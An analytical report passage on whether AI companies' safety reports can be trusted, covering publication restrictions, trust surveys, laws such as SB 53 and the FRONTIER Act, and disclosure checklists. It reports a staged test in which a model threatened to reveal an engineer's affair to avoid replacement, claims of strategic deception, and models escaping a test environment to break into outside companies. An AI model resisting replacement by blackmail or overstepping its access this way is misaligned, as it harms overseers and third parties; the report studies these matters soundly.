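Professors' moves to companies complicate any claim that authority has passed from universities to companies. When a professor joins a company, her next paper counts as the company's, although she earned her reputation at a university. Colleagues who trusted her work last year will probably still trust it. Citations can therefore shift from universities to companies without any reader changing their mind about whom to trust. The move does change her freedom to publish, and it leaves fewer people outside the companies who can check the companies' claims.

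By 2026 many researchers were moving between companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, which tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, was among those who joined Anthropic. Zeki relies on public information and may have missed some people.

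This traffic makes agreement between companies less informative. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may reach similar conclusions about a danger partly because the people who designed their tests learned their methods in the same place.

### Findings that companies keep back

Readers can cite only what companies publish, and some companies have been publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found that output fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind. In 2022, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to a count reported by Sifted. Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published less in 2024, so delays in indexing may explain part of the fall.

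In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had deliberately made it harder to publish research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. They said this was meant to protect the company's lead. Nolan adds that the new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

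An embargo on a training method deprives outsiders of some knowledge but does not mislead them about safety. The allegation that the lab also withheld unflattering results is more serious. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports the researchers' statement that the lab had held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse. It had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the motive cannot have been only to make Google look good. All these articles rely on one newspaper investigation, so they do not corroborate one another.

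OpenAI faced a similar accusation that December. *WIRED* reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable findings from its economic research, such as estimates of the jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the economic research team, had left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes his farewell message, which described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Sources told *WIRED* that at least one other team member had left.

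Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that OpenAI's chief economist reports to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs and is a veteran of political damage control. It also recalls that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research, left in 2024. Brundage said he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about because so many people reviewed what a high-profile company put out. OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had widened its economic research since hiring the chief economist. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that a company bringing AI into the world should build solutions as well as raise problems.

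Kwon's argument is reasonable for a business, but it is also a good reason for readers not to treat the business as a university. Choosing which studies to publish can mislead them even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company completes 20 studies of its products, and half of them find a serious problem. If it publishes nine of the reassuring studies and three of the worrying ones, 75% of the studies readers see are reassuring, and no referee could detect the selection by reading the papers.

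Medical researchers partly address this problem by registering many clinical trials before the trials begin, so outsiders can notice when the results never appear. AI companies could similarly publish a list of the safety tests they plan to run on a model, and later account for each one in the system card.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked machine learning researchers whom they trusted. In the autumn of 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had presented papers at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Only 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents said how much they would trust an organisation that could strongly shape advanced AI to do so "in the best interests of the public". Each person rated five randomly chosen organisations from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal).

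Scientific associations and intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN scored highest, above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than other technology companies but less than the scientific bodies, and they trusted Facebook the least of the American firms. Respondents working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in a survey the year before.

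The researchers gave these answers three years before ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI had just added a for-profit arm. Scientific associations are not universities either, though academics run many of them.

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found through conference programmes. Among the experts, 55% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, as did 59% of the public. Similar shares, 53% of experts and 62% of the public, had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

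The experts' confidence in AI companies varied with where they worked. About 60% of those at universities lacked confidence, compared with 39% of those at private firms. Company staff may know about precautions that outsiders cannot see. People who already trust companies may also be more willing to work for them, or employees may come to share their employer's views. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

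In a much larger survey, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" The existential threat from advanced AI was not their main concern, as the title of Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests. The question was about worries, not trust, but the answers are a reason to be careful about treating citations as agreement. A researcher may regularly use a frontier lab's work on alignment without sharing the lab's view of which dangers matter most.

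### Surveys of the public

Americans have long trusted university researchers on AI more than some of the companies that build it. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported on a 2018 survey of 2,000 adults, which Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest, while only 18% had that much confidence in Facebook to manage it.

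The survey question closest to epistemic authority is whom people trust for guidance on AI safety. Bryson Gillette put it to 2,000 American adults in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. University AI researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted, while one in five respondents trusted nobody.

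The poll also used a quiz to sort people by how much they knew about current AI. In the lowest group, 15% of the sample, company executives and engineers were trusted as much as university researchers. In the highest group, 24% of the sample, about a quarter trusted no one. These results do not establish that knowledge causes distrust, because the quiz was not neutral. Respondents got credit for recognising that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so those who shared the sponsor's worries were likelier to score well.

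Anthropic's own survey of nearly 52,000 Americans also found little trust in AI companies. Only 15% trusted them to make decisions about AI's development and use, according to Futurum's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate that distrust.

Many people distrust governments as well as companies, at least in the West. In an Ada Lovelace Institute poll covered by TechRound, 84% of people feared that the British government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. Stanford HAI, drawing on surveys in more than 30 countries, reports that people in Southeast Asia have the most trust in their governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

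People can distrust companies and still accept their involvement in research. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 52% supported industry funding for AI research and 46.5% supported federal funding. Support for industry funding rose with faith in science as an institution, from 42% among those with the least to 64.5% among those with the most. Many people who have strong faith in science apparently do not see corporate money as a threat to it.

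### The same trial with a different funder

Surveys record what people say about companies in general, while an experiment can show whether a company's name changes how they read a particular result. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues ran such an experiment on doctors in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012).

The team sent 503 American internists short summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The summaries described trials of high, medium or low rigour. The team also randomly varied the funding statement, which named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a government agency) or no funder. Because the statement was assigned at random, it could not reflect real differences between company trials and public ones.

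The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after one of medium rigor. The odds also depended on the funder, and were about half as high (0.52 times) when a company was listed as when the NIH was. If 50% of doctors would have been willing to prescribe the drug after an NIH trial, about 34% would have been willing after the same trial with company funding. Doctors also rated the company trials as less rigorous and had less confidence in the results.

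They applied this discount at every level of rigour, but it was smaller than the effect of quality. Multiplying the two ratios (3.07 × 0.52 ≈ 1.6) suggests that a highly rigorous company trial still beat a medium-quality NIH trial. Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the journal that published the study, argued that doctors should judge a trial by its design and data, since academic researchers also have careers to advance. His advice works best when readers can see both. When they can't, some discount for the funder is sensible, given the gap between company and nonprofit cancer studies that Goldman cited.

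The experiment makes it plausible that readers of AI reports are also more sceptical of a company's claims about its own product, but it cannot show that they are, or by how much. Doctors in 2012 had lived through well-known scandals over drug companies that hid unfavourable results, and they could often turn to publicly funded trials instead. Readers of a system card seldom have a second source. They may also credit the company with expertise, because it knows the model better than anyone, and this could offset or outweigh their scepticism. The doctors also reported what they would do about hypothetical drugs, which is weaker evidence than records of what they prescribed to patients.

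Researchers could run the AI version cheaply by showing machine learning experts the same safety evaluation under the name of Anthropic, a university or METR, and asking how likely the conclusion is to be true. A second version could vary how much of the raw data is included, to test whether sharing it makes up for the source having a stake in the result.

### Cited but distrusted

Meta has the widest gap between citations and trust. In 2019, machine learning researchers rated Facebook, as Meta was then called, the least trustworthy American technology firm. Over the next five years, Meta's generative AI papers averaged 196 citations each, more than those of any university or any other company except OpenAI. Meta had released its Llama models for download, and researchers who build on a model usually cite the paper that describes it. They could run the models themselves, so they didn't need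 to trust Meta's motives.

The survey questions explain some of the disagreement between citations and surveys. Zhang and colleagues asked about acting in the public interest, and Pew asked about responsible development. Neither asked whether companies report their results accurately. A professor can believe Google's measurements, cite them, and still doubt that Google would delay a profitable product. But a reader who accepts a safety claim in a system card needs to trust both that the testers are competent and that the company would publish a bad result. Citations are some evidence of the companies' competence, but not of their willingness to publish bad results.

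The mismatch between citations and trust is hardest to dismiss on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are each cited more for safety research than any of the six universities, yet Americans looking for guidance on AI safety would rather turn to university researchers. Those researchers often have no independent evidence about a new model. Someone who distrusts a company, and so asks a professor whether its new model is dangerous, may get an answer that the professor took from the company's system card.

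## How journalists, expert panels and laws rely on company reports

Most people who hear about a system card's findings get them from journalists, expert panels or officials, who may leave out the conditions that made a statement accurate. This happened with the blackmail test in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the model would soon be taken offline and replaced by a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic reported that the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails said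 the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system did not share those values.

The testers had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models. The company did not think its concerns about the model's conduct amounted to a major new risk.

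The 84% figure is compatible with "rare" because it is the rate of blackmail inside a scenario that Anthropic built to produce it. If such a situation arose in one of every million conversations, and the model never resorted to blackmail otherwise, blackmail would occur less than once per million conversations. The card has no estimate of how often such situations arise, and its account of the test omits the number of runs behind the 84%. With 100 runs, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

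News stories appeared within a day. Nolan (2025) made clear near the top of *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* that the test was fictional, but someone who saw only the headline could easily have believed that the engineer and the affair were real.

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) changed the finding slightly with the word "ability". Any competent language model can write a threatening email, and Anthropic was testing whether Opus 4 would choose to. The article was careful to mention that the emails were fictional and to explain that Anthropic had put the model in a stricter safety category largely because of the risk from nuclear and biological weapons. At least one trade news site wrongly reported that the blackmail result had led to the stricter category.

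The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* included the 84% figure without its conditions, although the article said that the number needed context. The headline also mentioned an independent finding that Claude engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model. Apollo Research, which made that finding, had compared Claude only with models it had already studied, and had tested an early version that was too ready to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic believed it had largely fixed that problem before release.

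A wide public therefore learned of the threat, the affair and the percentage, but headlines mostly omitted that the model had been instructed to think about long-term goals and given no other option. Journalists were not solely to blame, since headlines are too short to describe a test design and Anthropic had itself titled the passage "Opportunistic blackmail" and written that the model "will often attempt" blackmail.

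On the day of release, the reporters had only Anthropic's account of the result. A month later the company published *Agentic Misalignment*, a follow-up study in which models from several other developers also resorted to blackmail in a similar scenario. It also released the code, so outsiders could repeat the experiment.

Some critics regard such findings as publicity. In November 2025 CBS's *60 Minutes* covered the blackmail test and asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the charge that the company's warnings were "safety theater" and good branding. He replied that people could already verify some of the findings, while others depended on how the future turned out. A month earlier David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Amodei rejected this, noting that the California safety law his company had backed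 exempted smaller firms from the law's main requirements.

Anthropic's motives do not settle whether the result is true. Amodei's reply is convincing about the test itself, since anyone with access to the model and the scenario can rerun it. It is less convincing about the broader impression that Claude might blackmail its users, which no staged test can confirm. The card's statement that the behaviour was rare is some evidence against the critics, because a company that mainly wanted headlines had little reason to include it.

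### An expert panel's asterisks

Governments learn about AI risks partly from expert panels, which also rely on company reports. The best-known panel, led by Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report, which the British government publishes. Many of the report's authors work at universities. In the 2026 edition, the reference list uses an asterisk to mark "industry-affiliated references", defined as papers published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half of their authors affiliated with one.

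Of the first 50 references, 33 have an asterisk, including 22 of the first 25 but only 11 of the next 25, so the sample is a poor guide to the rest of the list. Judging by their titles, many of the early references introduce language, image, video and robot models, for which the developer is the obvious source. Eight of the 33 are system cards or model cards, including the Claude Opus 4 card with the blackmail test.

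The panel did not apply its rule consistently. Four references in the sample have no asterisk, though they are papers written mostly or entirely by people at Google and its sister companies: *Attention Is All You Need*, the AlphaFold 3 paper, and papers on the PaLM-E robot model and the Conformer speech model. The paper on the Octo robot model does have an asterisk, but most of its authors were at universities when they wrote it.

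The panel cited all four unmarked Google papers in their journal or conference versions, and all 33 marked works as company documents, web pages or preprints. In this sample, the asterisk mostly identifies company work that the panel cited in an unreviewed form. That is a useful warning, but it differs from what the note describes, and counting asterisks would underestimate the panel's reliance on companies.

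The panel deserves credit for flagging these sources. Like the funding statement on a drug trial, the asterisk lets readers discount a claim. The panel could not have left the flagged sources out, because it would then have had little to report about the newest models. But it uses the same asterisk for a company's statement that a model accepts images and for a statement that the model is below a danger threshold, which is far harder to check. Readers would learn more if the panel used a separate symbol for results that outsiders have reproduced.

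Companies probably gain some authority when an expert panel cites their reports. A minister who quotes the panel is unlikely to mention the asterisk, so a claim from a system card may reach parliament with a Turing Award winner's name attached. The panel's members may have judged the claim plausible, and that judgment has some value, but they will seldom have tested the claim.

### California's SB 53

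California was the first American state to make companies publish these reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have more duties.

California's AI safety law requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, the report includes the model's intended uses, restrictions and supported languages. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can satisfy these duties, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, so companies that already published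 cards could largely continue their existing practice. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks, so the law doesn't require their tests to be good.

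Other reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. These are due every three months or, as Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* notes, on another schedule the developer specifies. The public sees neither kind of report, because *SB 53* exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised incident summaries, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which praises the law for choosing disclosure over technical rules.

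SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish a yearly report, which gives the public one source that the companies did not write. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first false statement or missing report, and up to $3 million for later violations. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according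 to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In the European Union, regulators see much more of these reports than the public does. A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agrees to send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office, normally before it puts one of the most capable models on the market. In the report, the company explains how it assessed and reduced the model's risks and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

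Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. But the AI Act behind the code binds all four, and a company that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

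EU officials can therefore question evidence that outside researchers never see. This makes independent checking possible without exposing trade secrets, but the public has to trust the officials as well as the company. The checking also depends on whether the AI Office has enough qualified staff to find weak points in a long technical report.

### How California's law is working

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the most detailed assessment of SB 53 so far. According to the report, policymakers have to act before they have good evidence about AI risks, and the companies hold much of the expertise. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

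A year after the law passed, reliance on company reports had advanced further than efforts to verify them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but they also want California to build its capacity for evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They treat basic questions as undecided, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

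The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had made the same point more harshly a year earlier, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It objected that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves the state dependent on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

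The Carnegie team discloses several relevant job moves. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the state policy report that first proposed "trust but verify", is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, is now at OpenAI, and another writer has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. The analysis is therefore not an outsider's view of either the companies or the state, though these moves do not make it wrong, and few other people know the subject as well.

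On 18 November 2026, eight days after the Carnegie report, Newsom's administration proposed going much further. Under the recommendations described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. California has passed a law, SB 813, that sets up state-approved verification organisations, but Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that it doesn't require companies to use them. A company that does can mention the audit if somebody later sues it, and a court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive.

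### Whether liability can replace peer review

These laws might seem to make peer review unnecessary, because the threat of punishment for lying about catastrophic risk gives readers a reason to believe a company without relying on its goodwill. A lawsuit can also uncover things that a referee working from the manuscript would miss, since an attorney general who sues can demand internal emails and test logs and question staff under oath. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who may be the people most likely to know that a report is false.

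But many mistakes in research are honest. Suppose a company's testers write poor prompts, fail to draw out a model's dangerous ability and report that they found none. The report may be entirely true, and if the testers acted reasonably, the company has broken no law. A good referee would have asked how hard they tried. Anthropic's judgment on automated research could also be an honest mistake.

A company can also not know what its own models have done. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, stress that Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins at the time. If Anthropic had said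 in good faith that spring that it knew of no such incidents, a rule against false statements would probably not have helped.

Liability could make the reports less useful. Company lawyers will prefer "we did not observe this behaviour" to "the model cannot do this", because the first statement is harder to prove false. A referee might instead ask for a definite claim supported by evidence.

California is suing OpenAI. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses it of deceptive safety claims. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The case may bring out internal evidence that no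 referee would have seen, but it comes after the break-in, and review before publication is supposed to find problems while they can still be fixed.

The threat of a fine gives readers some reason to believe that a company is not inventing its results, but much less reason to think that its tests could find a danger. Someone with the right expertise and access still has to examine the methods.

### The FRONTIER Act

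The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would give that job to licensed organisations. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill aims partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

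The duties grow with the size of the company. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model, and they could not knowingly make false statements, with a good-faith exception like California's. Large developers would also have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation.

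Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best* explains that an auditor would check whether a company did what its framework promised, while a verification organisation would judge whether the framework itself is good enough. Liability for false statements does not cover that second question. A company that followed a useless testing plan could pass the audit but should fail the verification.

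The process would work like this:

1. The Commerce Department licenses an organisation after approving its methods, its staff's qualifications and its independence from the AI industry.
2. The developer gives the organisation access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If the access is limited in any important way, the organisation has to describe the limits in its report.
3. At least every six months, the organisation sends its assessment to the department and the developer at the same time.
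4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the organisation then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The department can review redactions that officials consider too broad.

The bill would be stricter than current practice in some ways. Anthropic saw METR's summary in draft, whereas the bill would send the assessment to the government and the company at the same time. A named official at the verification organisation would also have to sign it. The organisation would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. Unlike a journal editor, who can reject a paper, the organisation could not block a release itself. Breaking the rules could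 cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

The bill also has weaknesses. It defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Technical experts can help estimate both, but weighing the value of a new medicine against a small chance of mass death is not a purely technical judgment. Verification organisations would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless a victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Immunity may persuade cautious experts to take on the work, and a bad assessor could still lose its licence, but immunity removes one reason to be thorough. The developer would choose the organisation, and presumably pay it, which could affect its independence.

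Supporters include Freedman and Hadfield, who compare the system to financial audits and drug approval. Both have ties to the idea, as Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes verification organisations, and Hadfield was one of the experts who advised California on its November recommendations. Some in the industry objected to similar rules in an earlier draft, calling its auditing regime "aggressive", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

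LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

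## What the reports disclose and what they leave out

California's law requires large developers to publish the results of their risk assessments but lets them decide how much to say about the tests. Researchers have written stricter standards and scored company reports against them. Most of these studies measure how well a company describes its evidence rather than how good the evidence is, so a useless test described in full can score higher than an excellent one the company barely describes.

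### The STREAM checklist

The most detailed standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, covers written tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and frontier labs. They noticed that companies present these tests in the style of scientific preprints but often omit basic details of method. They followed the example of medicine, where reporting guidelines tell researchers what to include when they publish a clinical trial.

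The checklist's 28 items cover what threat the test relates to, how the testers wrote and graded it, how hard they worked at elicitation, how the model and human experts scored, and how the company got from the scores to its conclusion. Some items apply only to certain tests. For instance, those about human graders don't apply when another AI model did the grading.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed reports available in the first half of 2025. Two analysts separately scored most of the tests, though only one made the first assessment of Google DeepMind's report. All three authors then agreed on the scores, and the companies' safety teams could object before the scores became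 final.

For each criterion, Reed and colleagues took the best score from any test in any report. By that generous measure, the companies together at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8. Individual tests scored lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

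The companies could have improved their reports by copying one another. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its virology results, which the other two did not, but left out the human experts' scores, which the other two had included. Its chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The experts had answered a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model, but the overall picture is still very different from the one in Google's chart.

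No report met the other seven criteria. None included a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or stated what result would have overturned its conclusion.

Companies have reasons for some of these gaps. A sample question might help someone build a weapon, or end up in a later model's training data. Details of elicitation might help attackers or be worth money to a rival. Reed and colleagues reply that a company can black out the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in an earlier study, and that publishing one question does little to spoil a test. If details are too dangerous to print, a company can still meet the STREAM criterion by showing them to an independent body and publishing that body's statement.

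Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for not saying what would have changed the company's mind. "We would have reached the opposite conclusion if the model had scored above 60% on these two tests" reveals no dangerous information. A better excuse is that the science is young and companies want to weigh all the evidence together rather than commit to a number. Reed and colleagues accept this, and ask only that companies publish an indicative set of results in advance, which they would be free to reinterpret later. OpenAI already had indicative thresholds, and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they combined. Anthropic's 85% threshold on CoBench, in the Mythos 5.1 card, is the kind of statement Reed and colleagues wanted. But Anthropic relied most on its staff's impressions for that judgment, and it set no threshold for those.

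The study is small, and all three authors had helped write the checklist they applied. The models it describes are now several generations old, and the authors had the impression that reports were getting more detailed.

### One test in two formats

The best example of why these details matter is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, created it. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks the one correct answer from a list. SecureBio recommends a version in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and later tested the same two OpenAI models that way:

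| Format | o1 | o3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the one correct answer (OpenAI's report) | 59% | 59% | none |
| Identify all correct answers (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% | +9 points |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than its predecessor at troubleshooting virology experiments. But when tested in SecureBio's format, o3 scored about a quarter higher than its predecessor.

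The first format is easier, partly because guessing works more often. With four options, a model that guesses will pick the single right answer 25% of the time, but if any combination of the four could be right, it will pick the exact combination only about one time in 15. The first format also rewards shallow knowledge, because a model that recognises one obviously correct answer gets full marks without judging the rest. A model that understands all four options cannot score any higher on that question. Reed and colleagues think both OpenAI models may have reached the highest score that the easier format could usefully measure.

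There is no sign that OpenAI meant to hide anything. It stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the two rows of the table are not perfectly comparable. For a different test, on laboratory protocols, it explained clearly that it had replaced multiple choice with open-ended answers, but it did not warn that the format of this test might be too easy to separate the two models. A referee who knew the test would probably have asked for the harder version before accepting that nothing had changed.

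### Whether the results support the conclusions

Even if a report met every item on the checklist, the company could still draw the wrong conclusion from its results. To conclude that a model is safe, a company needs test results, a reason to think those results mean the model is not dangerous, and some assurance that the testers elicited the model's full ability. The 2025 reports included plenty of results but rather little about elicitation, and they often barely explained how the results bore on whether the model was dangerous.

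OpenAI wrote that its models were almost able to give novices real help in making known biological threats, which would put them over its high-risk threshold. It reported four written biology tests for o3, which scored near the top of the scale on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. If anything, those results suggest that the model was dangerous, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the hardest stages of making a weapon. The only detailed evidence it shared was six multiple-choice tests, and it did not say whether a model could outscore experts on them and still be safe.

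Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller of its two new models, was below its threshold for biological weapons. The company gave cut-off scores for many tests but mostly did not explain what the scores meant or which tests had led to this judgment. On one set of cybersecurity tests, it reported only that Claude Opus 4 had done generally better than an older model on three simulated networks, two of which the older model had already broken into.

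The reported scores may also have been too low. On part of a test of AI research skills, one of Anthropic's models scored 0.21 when the company tested it, after scoring 0.51 when METR tested it. Anthropic warned that the two figures were not directly comparable, but did not say why. On Google DeepMind's only test of AI research, its model scored about 0.15 with one attempt at each task, and about 0.72 when the company recalculated the score to allow several. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods of eliciting the models' abilities, the success rate on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

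Meta's model still wasn't dangerous, so the company had reached the right conclusion for a bad reason. The same may be true of the other companies. Answering questions about virology is far easier than growing a virus, and a model could beat experts on a written test while giving a novice little practical help. The companies also had other evidence, such as experts' open-ended attempts to misuse the models. But if they based their conclusions on that evidence, they should have said so in the reports. They could have explained this in a paragraph without revealing any secrets. A good explanation is not always needed, since Google DeepMind's cybersecurity results were low enough to make its reassuring conclusion plausible without one.

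### A close reading of the Fable 5 card

A year later the leading cards ran to hundreds of pages, and missing results were no longer the main complaint. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's team assessed only the documents, not the models.

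The team found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's own testing software or private scoring methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. For a while, outsiders could not check anything because Anthropic had withdrawn both models in response to a US export control directive.

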